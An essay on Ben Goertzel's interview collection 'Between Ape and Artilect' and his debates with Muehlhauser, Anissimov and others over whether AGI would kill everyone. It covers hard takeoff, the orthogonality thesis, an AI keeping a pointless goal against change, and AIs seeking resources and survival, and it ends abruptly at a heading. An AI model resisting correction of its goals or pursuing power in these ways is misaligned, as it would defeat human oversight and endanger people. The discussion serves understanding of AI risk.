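# Ben Goertzel's "Between Ape and Artilect" and its conversations about AI risk

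## What the book is and how its conversations were made

Ben Goertzel's *Between Ape and Artilect* (2014) is a collection of 26 written conversations about technologies that could change what human beings are. Goertzel, an American AI researcher, takes part in all of them. The other speakers are scientists, engineers and futurists. Most of the conversations took place between late 2010 and 2012 and first appeared in H+ Magazine, an online magazine of transhumanism, the movement for using technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and involuntary death. Humanity+, the non-profit behind the magazine, also published the book.

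The main subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software or hardware with thinking abilities at least as broad as a human's. Nobody had built an AGI when the speakers talked, so they mostly argued about what would happen if somebody did. Many of them expected AGI to lead to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task. They disagreed about whether that would be an existential risk, one that could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity values.

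"Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's word for a machine vastly more intelligent than humans. De Garis appears in three of the chapters. Goertzel writes that he chose the title because the present is a time of transition, when people still have minds and bodies much like those of apes but are close to engineering other kinds of minds. His epigraph is a line in which Nietzsche likens man to a rope between the animal and the Superman, stretched over an abyss.

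### Goertzel and the people he argues with

Goertzel trained as a mathematician and has spent most of his career trying to build AGI. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) lists him as chief executive of Novamente, his AI company, from 2001 to 2011, and then as its chairman. In 2008 he founded the OpenCog Foundation, which coordinates work on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. OpenCog combines several AI methods, including a system Goertzel invented for reasoning with uncertain information. He also founded the AGI conference series, which held its first full conference in Memphis in March 2008.

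From 2010 to 2012, while the interviews were going on, a Hong Kong technology grant paid for seven programmers to make video-game characters that ran on OpenCog, and Goertzel helped direct the work. So when he and a guest discuss whether people should hold back from building AGI, they are partly discussing his own work. That work gave him a motive to play down the danger, but it also meant he had thought in some detail about how to build such a system.

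His main opponents in the book came from the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety and in 2013 changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute wanted to make sure that the first AGI would be what it called Friendly AI, an AGI whose goals are reliably good for humans. Goertzel held the title of director of research there in 2008, when the institute and Novamente were both funding OpenCog, according to GreaterWrong's *Ben Goertzel*, a short online profile. UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a university page from around the same time, gives him the same title. How much the job involved is unclear, and Goertzel leaves it out of the work history in his CV. He later became an adviser to the institute and still was one in October 2013, when MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) listed his positions.

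While advising the institute, Goertzel openly rejected its best-known argument, that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness is almost certain to kill everyone. He calls this the Scary Idea. The disagreement has continued since the book. In his introduction to a recent debate, *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*, Shapira described Goertzel as generally optimistic about AGI and strongly at odds with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's leading thinker.

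Luke Muehlhauser, who debates Goertzel at greater length than anyone else in the book, was the institute's executive director. Michael Anissimov, another of the guests, worked there as well. These were people who shared most of their assumptions with Goertzel, and Muehlhauser began by listing them. As he put it in Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, the two seemed to agree on six things:

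- Involuntary death is bad, and the right technology can prevent it.
- Merging with technology can enhance humans.
- Humanity is on a risky course in general, because its technologies are powerful, people are often stupid, and they are unlikely to halt progress voluntarily.
- AGI is likely this century.
- AGI will completely transform the world. It is a potential existential risk, but it could also be the best thing that ever happens to humanity.
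- A good result will take careful effort.

The remaining dispute is fairly narrow, over what the careful effort should consist of and how likely disaster is without it. Muehlhauser suspected that it came from a deeper disagreement about how to reason in general, and much of the first part of his exchange with Goertzel is about that.

Goertzel was chairman of Humanity+ in mid-2011, according to *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011). He was vice chairman by October 2013, according to MIRI's page, and chairman again by the time of his 2021 CV. He therefore headed the organisation for at least part of the time he was interviewing people for its magazine, and he had also edited for the magazine on and off since 2008. Presumably nobody else had much say over how these conversations turned out.

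### How he made the conversations

Goertzel writes in his introduction that in late 2010 he decided to turn some of his running discussions with researchers into something more formal. He emailed each person a list of questions, replied to their answers, and carried on the exchange by email. Then he edited the results into one continuous conversation. The text reads like quick talk, but each speaker had time to think, and Goertzel decided the order of the material.

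Goertzel writes that only a few of the chapters are interviews in the classical sense, and that in most of them "I inject a lot of my own ideas and opinions". He explains that he likes to talk too much and that, unlike most reporters, he has expertise in his guests' fields. This mostly helps a reader who wants to understand the argument about AI risk, because it puts an AGI builder's objections next to the claims they are aimed at. But Goertzel had more control than his guests over what got discussed, since he wrote the questions and edited the result, so a guest's silence on some point may only mean that Goertzel did not ask about it. Nothing suggests that he misrepresented anyone.

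The Muehlhauser chapter, by contrast, belongs to a series that Muehlhauser ran in 2012 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality with close ties to the Singularity Institute. LessWrong Wiki's *Muehlhauser interview series on AGI* has three guests: Goertzel, in two parts, and the researchers Pei Wang and Bill Hibbard. Goertzel also interviewed Wang, who has a chapter in his book. In Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), an exchange that began that April, Muehlhauser presented Wang with a tidied-up version of the list of agreed points. Wang accepted it but said his agreement depended on what the statements meant.

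In this series, Muehlhauser chose the opening topic and Goertzel had to defend his own views. Most entries in the LessWrong version are dated. Muehlhauser opened on 13 January 2012, and Goertzel replied at length the same day. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts on 11 April. Muehlhauser stopped on 1 May, writing that the two had "reached the point of diminishing marginal returns", and gave Goertzel the last word. Goertzel used it partly to thank the institute for its Singularity Summit conferences and for getting the public to think about difficult questions, whether or not its views were correct.

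In his introduction, Goertzel describes the dialogues as pieces from H+ Magazine and writes that all but one, in which de Garis interviews him, concentrate on the other person's ideas. The Muehlhauser dialogue does not quite fit this description, because it is at least as much about Goertzel's ideas as about Muehlhauser's, and it is unclear whether H+ Magazine ever ran it. Muehlhauser, one of Goertzel's critics, set the agenda and published the dialogue on his own side's website, which makes it better evidence of what the Singularity Institute wanted to argue than an interview that Goertzel designed.

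Goertzel changed only the formatting of the conversations for the book, but he reworked some of their introductions and updated the notes on people's careers to January 2013. This can mislead readers about dates, because a speaker's job title may be nearly two years newer than the opinions printed under it. The Anissimov interview, for example, appeared in the magazine on 20 April 2011 as "Mitigating the Risks of Artificial Superintelligence", and a LessWrong discussion, *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov*, links to that original. The book shortens the title to "The Risks of Artificial Superintelligence".

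Goertzel conceded in the introduction that some of the material was already "a bit dated", and it is much more dated now. The conversations took place before deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, came to dominate AI research, and years before anyone built a large language model. The speakers had not read *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the case for existential risk from AI to a wide audience. Muehlhauser and Goertzel argue about an earlier paper by Bostrom, and Goertzel responded to the book separately in a 2015 essay with almost the same title.

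### What the book contains

Goertzel estimates that between half and two thirds of the chapters relate to AGI. The first few are mostly conversations with people who were trying to build it or work out what it would take. Itamar Arel talks about deep learning, then a minority approach to AGI. Pei Wang talks about what the term "AI" means, and Joscha Bach about understanding the mind. Linas Vepstas and Joel Pitt discuss open-source development, in which anyone may read and change a project's code.

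Pitt also wrote about AI safety with Goertzel. In February 2012, while the last of the dialogues were still under way, the two published *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, a good short guide to Goertzel's position at the time. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee that an advanced AGI would be friendly to humans. They denied that this leaves only two options, throttling AGI development or plunging recklessly into the unknown. In line with their title, they held that developers can still try to make a good outcome more likely.

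The rest of the book includes chapters on ageing, moving a mind from the brain to other hardware, tiny factories that build things molecule by molecule, and "sousveillance", in which ordinary people watch the powerful as well as being watched by them. Francis Heylighen discusses the global brain, the collective intelligence formed by people and their computers. Several later chapters are about religion, meditation and enlightenment. Goertzel pitched all of this at the level of a futurist conference panel, and he warns that readers with no background will get lost in places.

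Four of the five chapters on AI risk and machine ethics run consecutively from page 203 to page 294. The fifth, with Steve Omohundro, comes a little later, after the Heylighen chapter.

| Other speaker | Title in the book | Pages | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Anissimov | The Risks of Artificial Superintelligence | 203–226 | 24 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Rationality, Risk, and the Future of AGI | 227–268 | 42 |
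| Paul Werbos | Will Humanity Survive? | 269–282 | 14 |
| Wendell Wallach | Machine Morality | 283–294 | 12 |
| Steve Omohundro | The Wisdom of the Global Brain and the Future of AGI | 325–336 | 12 |

Werbos is known for early work on backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks. Wallach is an ethicist who has written about how machines might make moral decisions. Omohundro is a computer scientist whose work was already central to the safety debate. He had argued that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same aims, such as gaining resources and ensuring their own survival.

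The five chapters take up 104 of the book's 480 pages, a little over a fifth. The Muehlhauser dialogue is the longest chapter in the book, ten pages longer than the second longest, a conversation with Lincoln Cannon about transhumanist religion. Danger also comes up in other chapters, most dramatically with de Garis, who expects a war over whether to build artilects.

### Publication and reception

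Goertzel's own records differ on when the book came out. The copyright notice is dated 2013, his CV lists both 2013 and 2014, and the list on his website, Goertzel's *Books*, gives Humanity+ Press, 2014. Most likely he finished the text in 2013 and the press published it in early 2014, since the technology blog 33rd Square announced it as a new book on 11 March 2014.

Goertzel released the book under a Creative Commons licence (Attribution-NonCommercial-NoDerivs 3.0). Anyone may copy and share the whole book for free, as long as they credit him, make no money from it and do not distribute altered versions. Barnes & Noble's *Between Ape and Artilect* page also lists a paperback at 25 dollars.

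Hardly anyone seems to have reviewed the book, and the notice in 33rd Square's *Between Ape and Artilect* (2014) largely repeats the publisher's description.

The Muehlhauser dialogue drew responses on LessWrong from readers, most of them familiar with the institute's arguments. One commenter under *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* thought Goertzel a less careful thinker about AI after reading it, and complained that his intuitions were too vague even to be wrong. Others thought the two men were failing to understand each other, and one wondered whether such dialogues should always have a third person to translate. Another commenter guessed that this was because people on LessWrong tend to picture any AGI as a computer program, while people who think like Goertzel picture at least some AGIs as much like persons.

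## Would AGI built without a safety theory almost certainly kill everyone?

Goertzel explained his objections in an October 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the technology-ethics institute IEET also published on its website. He wrote it because readers had filled the comments on an earlier post about his AGI work. Several hoped that OpenCog, his AGI project, would fail so that it would not kill everybody. One told him that going ahead without being 100% sure it was safe was "committing the Holocaust".

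Goertzel described the Scary Idea as the claim that progress toward advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI", or something close to it, is highly likely to bring an involuntary end to the human race. Later in the same post he wrote "almost sure to kill us all", and in 2012 he wrote "almost certain". The later versions are stronger, since someone who puts the risk at 70% could accept "highly likely" but not "almost certain". "Provably" is also imprecise. Goertzel pointed out that a proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, and somebody has to decide which ones are reasonable.

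He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, and thought the same of nanotechnology and biotechnology. But he rejected the claim that AGI was highly likely to do so.

### The argument as Goertzel reconstructed it

Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics and had not found a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea. He therefore pieced one together from conversations and online material:

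- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly drift into having little respect for them.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely. The AGI repeatedly improves itself and becomes vastly more intelligent, and humans have little hope of stopping it.
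- Unless the AGI had a provably Friendly design to begin with, a hard takeoff will very likely produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel thought this made sense for anyone who accepted the premises. Even then, disaster may not be "almost certain". For example, if a hard takeoff were 80% likely, and 80% likely to end in disaster once it happened, the chance of disaster by this route would be 64%. Disaster would be almost certain only if both figures were close to 100% or there were other likely routes to it.

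Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence tends to bring a sense of connection with other beings. He did not think human values were fragile, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. This variation is weak evidence about AGI, because every past change in human values happened among humans, who share a biology and depend on one another. An AGI might not share that biology or depend on humans.

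Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual. He had no strong sense of how a takeoff would turn out if it started from an AGI that seemed friendly but came with no proof of friendliness. He was mostly arguing that nobody knew, which is a good reason to reject "almost certain" but does not show that the risk is low.

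Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. Physicists might revise the laws that the proof relied on, and nobody knows how to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into a mathematically precise goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. His own design for an AGI that might keep its original goals, called GOLEM, needed far too much computation to build. These difficulties are serious, but they do not count against the Scary Idea, because if AGI without a proof is deadly and a proof is impossible, nobody should build AGI.

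Goertzel's alternative was to build early-stage systems such as artificial toddlers and video-game characters, study their ethical behavior, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to continue or pause. This plan relies on the early systems being too weak for a hard takeoff. He was more worried that malicious people would get hold of them.

### Anissimov's case for the danger

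In his 2011 interview with Goertzel, Anissimov argued that people underestimated superintelligence because they imagined human intelligence was close to the best possible. He called humans "among the stupidest possible species smart enough to launch a civilization", in a passage that a reader quoted in *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov*. The reader objected that nobody can know this from one example. Another reader replied that *Homo erectus* and several other human species never launched a civilisation, and that this was also relevant data.

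Goertzel agrees with Anissimov here. In a 2026 debate with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he said it was absurd even to argue about whether humans are near the maximum.

Anissimov also asked whether one would rather base an AI on Hitler or Gandhi. One reader thought this understated the problem, because possible minds vary so much that the worst AI would be less like Hitler than like Cthulhu, H. P. Lovecraft's monstrous alien god. The same reader thought Anissimov was right to challenge Goertzel's confidence that he could design a working AI Nanny, an AI guardian for humanity.

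These points support the view that a superintelligence would be very powerful and that its starting values would matter greatly. They don't show how likely developers are to get those values wrong. In his conversation with Muehlhauser, Goertzel writes that Anissimov promised him a systematic, rigorous argument for the Scary Idea after the 2010 post. It had not arrived by March 2012.

### The quarrel over rationality

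After listing the six points on which he and Goertzel agreed, Muehlhauser turned to how each of them reasoned. He called his own method "technical rationality", which combines logic, probability theory and decision theory with psychologists' findings on how human brains depart from them.

Goertzel described himself as a huge fan of reason, but he thought Muehlhauser gave probability theory too much authority. Defenders of the theory rely on two well-known mathematical arguments. The physicist Richard Cox argued that anyone who uses numbers to rate how believable statements are, and meets a few consistency conditions, has to follow the rules of probability. The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that people whose degrees of belief break those rules will accept bets that lose them money whatever happens.

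De Finetti's argument applies, for example, to someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend $1.20 and get back $1 whether or not it rains.

Goertzel replied that arguments like these assume computing power that no real mind has. One of Cox's conditions, roughly, is that every way of reaching a conclusion must give it the same probability. A mind with limited time cannot work through every way and make the results agree.

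Muehlhauser answered that probability theory is an ideal that finite minds can approximate, and that science did better than faith and tradition because it came closer to the ideal. But Goertzel pointed out that no theorem identifies the best way to reason when computing power is very limited. He called it an act of faith to assume that the best way is to use the rules of probability explicitly. Muehlhauser accepted that no machine could run the ideal methods, but said his point was that they would be optimal given infinite computation.

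Goertzel is right that these theorems do not show that real people or machines should spend their time calculating probabilities, since a rule of thumb might serve them better. But Muehlhauser still has a standard for spotting mistakes, because the person with the two tickets has made one even if they had little time to think. The practical difference was fairly small, because OpenCog includes a system for reasoning with probabilities.

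An estimate of how likely AGI is to kill everyone doesn't follow from either view of probability. Goertzel used the subject to complain that people so devoted to rationality had never written down a rational argument for their most alarming belief.

### Random minds and "better safe than sorry"

Goertzel's main example was a guest lecture by Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, in a course he and his father taught at Rutgers University in 2010. As he paraphrases her, she told the students that a superhuman AGI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless its makers carefully based it on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When he asked why, she replied that a mind drawn at random from "mind space", the set of all possible minds, would have practically no chance of being friendly to humans.

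Goertzel answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, raise it in a caring way, and make it part of society. Salamon then fell back on the weaker claim that there was at least some risk, and that with stakes this high it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel says he had a similar argument with five other people from the institute's circle, including Yudkowsky and Anissimov. This is all Goertzel's recollection, and Muehlhauser sympathised with him provided it was accurate.

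Goertzel's answer refutes the argument in the form he reports. Almost any random arrangement of aircraft parts would fail to fly, but we can infer very little from that about the safety of aircraft. Salamon's side could make a better argument, though. Developers will try to build a friendly mind, but they may fail if friendly minds are rare and developers have poor control over what they produce. The dispute then depends on how precisely people can shape an AGI's goals and how much error is tolerable, and nobody in 2010 had good evidence on either.

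The retreat to "better safe than sorry" is a bigger problem, because a small risk and a large one justify different policies. Suppose other technologies give humanity a 5% chance of extinction this century, and a successful AGI would remove that danger. Building AGI would cut the risk of extinction to 1% if AGI itself had a 1% chance of killing everyone, but raise it to 95% if that chance were 95%.

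A 1% risk and a 95% risk both justify great care, since even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths. But at 1% the safer choice is to build AGI carefully, while at 95% it is to stop anyone from building it. Waiting for better safety research could be safer than either, depending on how fast that research reduces the risk and how fast the other dangers grow. Someone who argues for a 95% risk and then defends only the claim that the risk is "more than zero" has given up the argument for stopping AGI projects, even though they still seem to be making it.

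### What each side conceded

Goertzel asked the institute to publicly repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or say that it was a common intuition among its people and admit that no rigorous argument existed. He would have accepted an argument without mathematics if it was as careful as the philosopher David Chalmers's paper on the Singularity.

Muehlhauser replied the same day, 11 March 2012. He said that the Scary Idea was a commonly held view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to formalise the arguments and then write up those for "whatever I end up believing".

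His earlier paper with Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", claimed only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything people value. Goertzel thought this claim was almost obvious and much weaker than what people at the institute tended to tell him in conversation, by email and in blog comments.

Muehlhauser had conceded only that the argument was unpublished. It could still be correct, and Goertzel could not show that it was wrong.

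Goertzel made a similar admission at the end of the second part of Muehlhauser and Goertzel. He had a strong intuition that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could fully argue only that this seemed plausible. He wrote that in his case, as in Muehlhauser's, "reason is far weaker than intuition".

He still thought the two sides faced different burdens. In a modern democratic society, he said, a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but stopping other people's work takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This seems right as a description of how people treat most research. It is less persuasive as a rule for AGI, because a project that went wrong would also kill people who had no part in starting it. Regulators already make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before selling it,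 instead of waiting for critics to prove that it is deadly.

One reader of the conversation between Muehlhauser and Goertzel suggested that the institute's side could argue that neither it nor Goertzel knew anything useful about which goals are compatible with a very great ability to steer the world. That is a decent argument for caution, but it cannot support the claim that AGI built without a safety theory would almost certainly kill everyone.

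### The missing argument, step by step

Another LessWrong commenter, under the first part of the dialogue, found it strange that people said nobody had written the argument down, and set it out in four steps:

1. A hard takeoff will very quickly give the AI godlike power.
2. During the takeoff, the AI will come to understand its own workings and modify itself, and its goals will become fixed for good.
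3. Unless those goals include every value that matters to humans, the results of pursuing them with such power will be horrible.
4. Human values are not something an AI would arrive at by itself, so it will almost certainly lack them unless its makers program them in precisely.

The commenter thought only the hard takeoff was really speculative. Another reader disagreed, calling the arguments for fixed goals questionable and saying that no impressive technical argument supported either of the last two steps.

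A third pointed out that Goertzel was not working on random AIs. The original commenter answered that Goertzel must then believe that an AI whose goals start out close to human values will move toward them before its goals become fixed, or that the range of acceptable goals is wide enough that getting fairly close is enough, or both. The commenter thought both beliefs were articles of faith until people understood AI goals better. This exchange gets closer to the real disagreement than most of the dialogue does, and Goertzel has since tried to prove something like the claim that an AI's goals will settle in a good place.

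### Goertzel's view since the book

In his 2015 response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel summarised the book as arguing that advanced AI may be a major existential risk and that its development should be heavily regulated, perhaps even restricted to a small group of government-approved researchers. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, which is close to the full Scary Idea.

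Goertzel replied on 1 October 2025 with *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. In it he recalls that Yudkowsky visited his company Webmind in 2000, hoping to persuade the staff to stop building AGI or at least to think hard about safety. Goertzel grants that nobody can be certain AGI will not cause human extinction, but he calls the leap from uncertainty to "everybody dies" a "tremendous failure of imagination". Clark (2025) quotes this passage with approval in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*. Goertzel made essentially the same objection in 2010, but he has since become more hostile to provable safety. In 2010 he doubted that it was feasible, and the archive of his newsletter, *Eurykosmotron*, lists a May 2024 post headed "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept".

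In the 2026 debate, Shapira asked Goertzel for his probability of doom. Goertzel jokingly answered "π percent" because he thinks there is no rational way to estimate it. He agreed that a superintelligence could kill everyone, and added that a much weaker AI connected to military systems might be able to as well. He also thought weapons and warlike leaders would put humanity in substantial danger even without AGI.

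In 2010, Goertzel would not estimate the odds of a hard takeoff. He now expects human-level AGI around 2029, give or take a few years, and a massive increase in capability within six to twelve months of that. Because he largely accepts a fast takeoff, his optimism depends much more on the AGI having good values when the takeoff starts.

Goertzel says he has a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a compassionate superintelligence with the right design would probably remain compassionate as it modified itself. Roughly, it would have enough computing power to simulate the effects of a change before making it. He has not managed to prove this for an AGI that is only just at human level, which is when people would be setting its values. He thinks an AGI with bad values might become good, but he has not convinced himself that it would.

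For that stage he relies on design and upbringing. He still dismisses the argument about random minds. He told Shapira that it is like arguing that a random child won't love him, when he raised his own children in a specific way. Shapira replied that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion is inborn. Goertzel agreed that children are born with the capacity for it and that engineers would have to build it into an AGI. He thinks this is no harder than other major feats of engineering.

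He has begun to test the idea on a small scale, much as he proposed in 2010. His team's experimental agent, OmegaCLAW, combines a large language model with a separate long-term memory and can rewrite parts of its own code. It sometimes badly misunderstands what a user wants, and it has occasionally disabled itself with a faulty change. The team now has it test changes on a copy first. When he spoke to Shapira, the team had not yet added the goal system that is supposed to make it compassionate, so these trials had not tested that system.

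Goertzel worries most about the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when governments and companies might use AGIs against one another and race to upgrade them. He also said that the mainstream AI industry is not building AGI in the way he thinks would make it beneficial, so his optimism applies mostly to an AGI like his own. Even so, when Shapira asked whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research, he said yes, because he expects to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government. If he is wrong about that, the extra speed would help the developers he trusts least.

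## Could a superintelligence pursue a pointless goal?

The fear that AGI would kill everyone depends partly on the idea that an AI could be extremely capable and still care about nothing that matters to people. Muehlhauser and Goertzel argued about this using the example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Other writers usually make the same point with a "paperclip maximiser", an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

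Goertzel defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", so a system counts as intelligent if it is good at reaching its goal, whatever the goal. He raised a problem with this definition himself, which is that a machine that filled the universe with Mickey Mouse would count as very intelligent. He found the definition useful for building AI but felt that it left something out, because the machine's goal seemed stupid to him and "out of harmony with the Cosmos".

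Muehlhauser preferred to define intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", or roughly, skill at bringing about preferred outcomes in many kinds of situation. This definition also separates skill from goals, so he could not see what Goertzel meant by "stupid". If Goertzel meant that the goal was stupid by Goertzel's own standards, Muehlhauser agreed, but the machine would have no reason to use them. Goertzel predicted that in 100 years the smartest beings on Earth would think this distinction was rubbish, but admitted that he had no crisp alternative.

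Muehlhauser then suggested dropping the word "stupid" and asking what the machine would do. He imagined a machine far better than any human at achieving goals. Its utility function, which measures how much it values each outcome, is highest when every molecule looks like Mickey Mouse. He asked whether the machine would decide to change that function.

Muehlhauser thought a superintelligence would be unlikely to give up a pointless goal, for reasons he took from Omohundro. The machine would judge every option by its present goals, including the option of changing them. If it stopped wanting Mickey Mouse shapes, it would make fewer of them, so by its present standards the change would be a mistake. Similarly, most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their children, even if it also made them perfectly happy.

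### How a goal might drift

Goertzel replied in March 2012 that such a machine might not be possible. His argument had four steps:

1. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation compared with many other intelligent processes.
2. A highly intelligent system in the real world may therefore have to run partly on implicit processes, which it does not consciously direct and which interact with the world around it.
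3. If explicit goals do not wholly drive the system, it may drift away from some goals and toward others.
4. Filling the universe with Mickey Mouse is one of the goals it would drift away from.

Goertzel supported the first half of this argument by citing the amount of computation required. He called the claim about Mickey Mouse a strong intuition and admitted he had no rigorous argument for it. He added that Muehlhauser had no rigorous argument that a superintelligence strictly devoted to such a goal could exist.

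Today's AI systems give some support to the idea that explicit goals do not fully control behaviour. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models do not fully use their abilities when pursuing a goal. For example, most estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements reasonably well when that is their only task, but much worse when it is part of a larger one. This weakness could be temporary, though, and it does not show that implicit processes pull the models toward other goals.

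Muehlhauser's reply only partly applies to drift, because a goal can change without anyone deciding to change it. Someone who takes a job only for the money may years later care more about the job than the money. But a very capable machine would have a reason to watch for drift and correct it. Whether it could do so depends on how much computation that takes, which neither man estimated.

It is harder to see why drift would favour sensible goals. Goertzel tried to define a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it could interact freely with the universe and revise its top-level goals based on experience. But Muehlhauser was asking why the system would want to revise its goals. A goal that survived this process could still be terrible for humans.

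Drift is also a problem for Goertzel's own plan, since an AGI that people raise to be kind might become less kind over time. In his 2015 article on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel tended to agree that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals would probably abandon them eventually if it could freely modify itself.

He has since looked for ways to prevent this. His paper *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes giving an AGI a goal about its own goals. The proposal relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Roughly, if a process always brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion, repeating it leads to the same final point wherever it starts. Goertzel wants each round of self-modification to bring the AGI closer to a state in which its top-level goals stay the same. He also describes a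 version that lets the goals evolve at a moderate pace.

This is awkward for his 2012 position. The paper formally addresses how to keep top-level goals stable, whether or not those goals are kind. If the method works, a careless developer could presumably use it to preserve a pointless goal.

### What is possible and what is likely

In the second part of the dialogue, the discussion turned to Bostrom's paper "The Superintelligent Will". Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Goertzel replied that this might be true, "but who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He proposed instead an interdependency thesis, which holds that in practice intelligence and final goals depend heavily on each other, so systems at different levels of intelligence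 will tend to have different goals.

Both theses could be true, because Bostrom's is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist and Goertzel's is about which are likely. In 2015 Goertzel pointed out that nobody spends much time worrying that their head will turn into a three-headed robot chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, even though thermodynamics allows it in principle.

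Still, the orthogonality thesis is useful against the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent AI would automatically be good. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains it, training a very capable AI does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Pessimists and optimists therefore both need a further argument about whether the AI's goals will be bad or good.

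Goertzel now more or less accepts that a superintelligence could pursue a pointless goal. In their 2026 debate, Shapira separated three questions: whether a superintelligence with terrible values is possible, whether such minds are common among all possible AIs, and whether people will build one. Goertzel thought such a mind was probably possible, was less sure that such minds were common, and said the question to care about is what people will build. But he called the orthogonality thesis "dishonest and misleading", apparently because he thinks people treat a mere possibility as likely.

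Even if the interdependency thesis is true, a superintelligence could be bad for humans. A reader of the 2012 dialogue argued that silly goals won't attract funding, so the universe probably won't be tiled with paperclips, but it might end up full of money or "high national security". Those goals depend on human motives, much as Goertzel expects, but an AI that pursued them without limit could still be a disaster.

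Goertzel's evidence that greater intelligence tends to bring greater compassion comes mostly from animals. In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he argued that mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and that humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals do. But mammals also depend on parental care, which could explain much of their compassion, and developers don't have to build an AI that way.

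*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a more general argument against separating intelligence from values. In living things, the two evolved together because both serve survival and growth, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to doubt that animals could have evolved with arbitrary goals, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because developers can train a system on tasks that have nothing to do with its survival. AIs that did come to value their own survival and growth as organisms do might be more dangerous.

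### Pi, programs and persons

Bostrom had also claimed that a superintelligence that valued only calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. Goertzel objected that Bostrom gave no evidence for this. Calculating pi is fairly simple and may not need superintelligence, so he thought an AI with this goal would probably end up pursuing something "less idiotic" once it was connected to the real world.

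One commenter on the second part of the Muehlhauser-Goertzel dialogue called pi a horrible example, because people happily spend their lives proving theorems about it, inventing faster ways to calculate it and building custom supercomputers to do so. Another commenter thought this objection was a straw man, since Goertzel had never said a superintelligence would get bored.

The first commenter is right that a simple goal can make use of a lot of intelligence. There are always more digits of pi to find, and better algorithms and computers will find them faster. But people who love pi also care about food, friends and staying alive. Their example shows that an intelligent mind can be intensely interested in pi, but not that it could care about nothing else.

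How plausible such a mind seems depends on the kind of AI one imagines. Under the first part of Muehlhauser and Goertzel, the commenter who contrasted program-like with person-like AIs suggested a scale running from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises reward with unlimited computing power, to a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain. The commenter placed Goertzel's designs somewhere in the middle and thought people on LessWrong wanted to build something even more formal than AIXI.

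One can easily imagine swapping one goal for another in a program like AIXI, but in a copy of a human brain, a lone desire to make Mickey Mouse shapes would have to replace a lifetime of other desires. Another reader inferred that a human-like AI might have human-like values from the start or pick them up naturally. Someone else answered that a mind could be a person without human values, and that thinking of an AI as human-like doesn't make it so. Goertzel would therefore have to show that his design is human-like in the ways that matter for values.

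### Would different AIs seek the same means?

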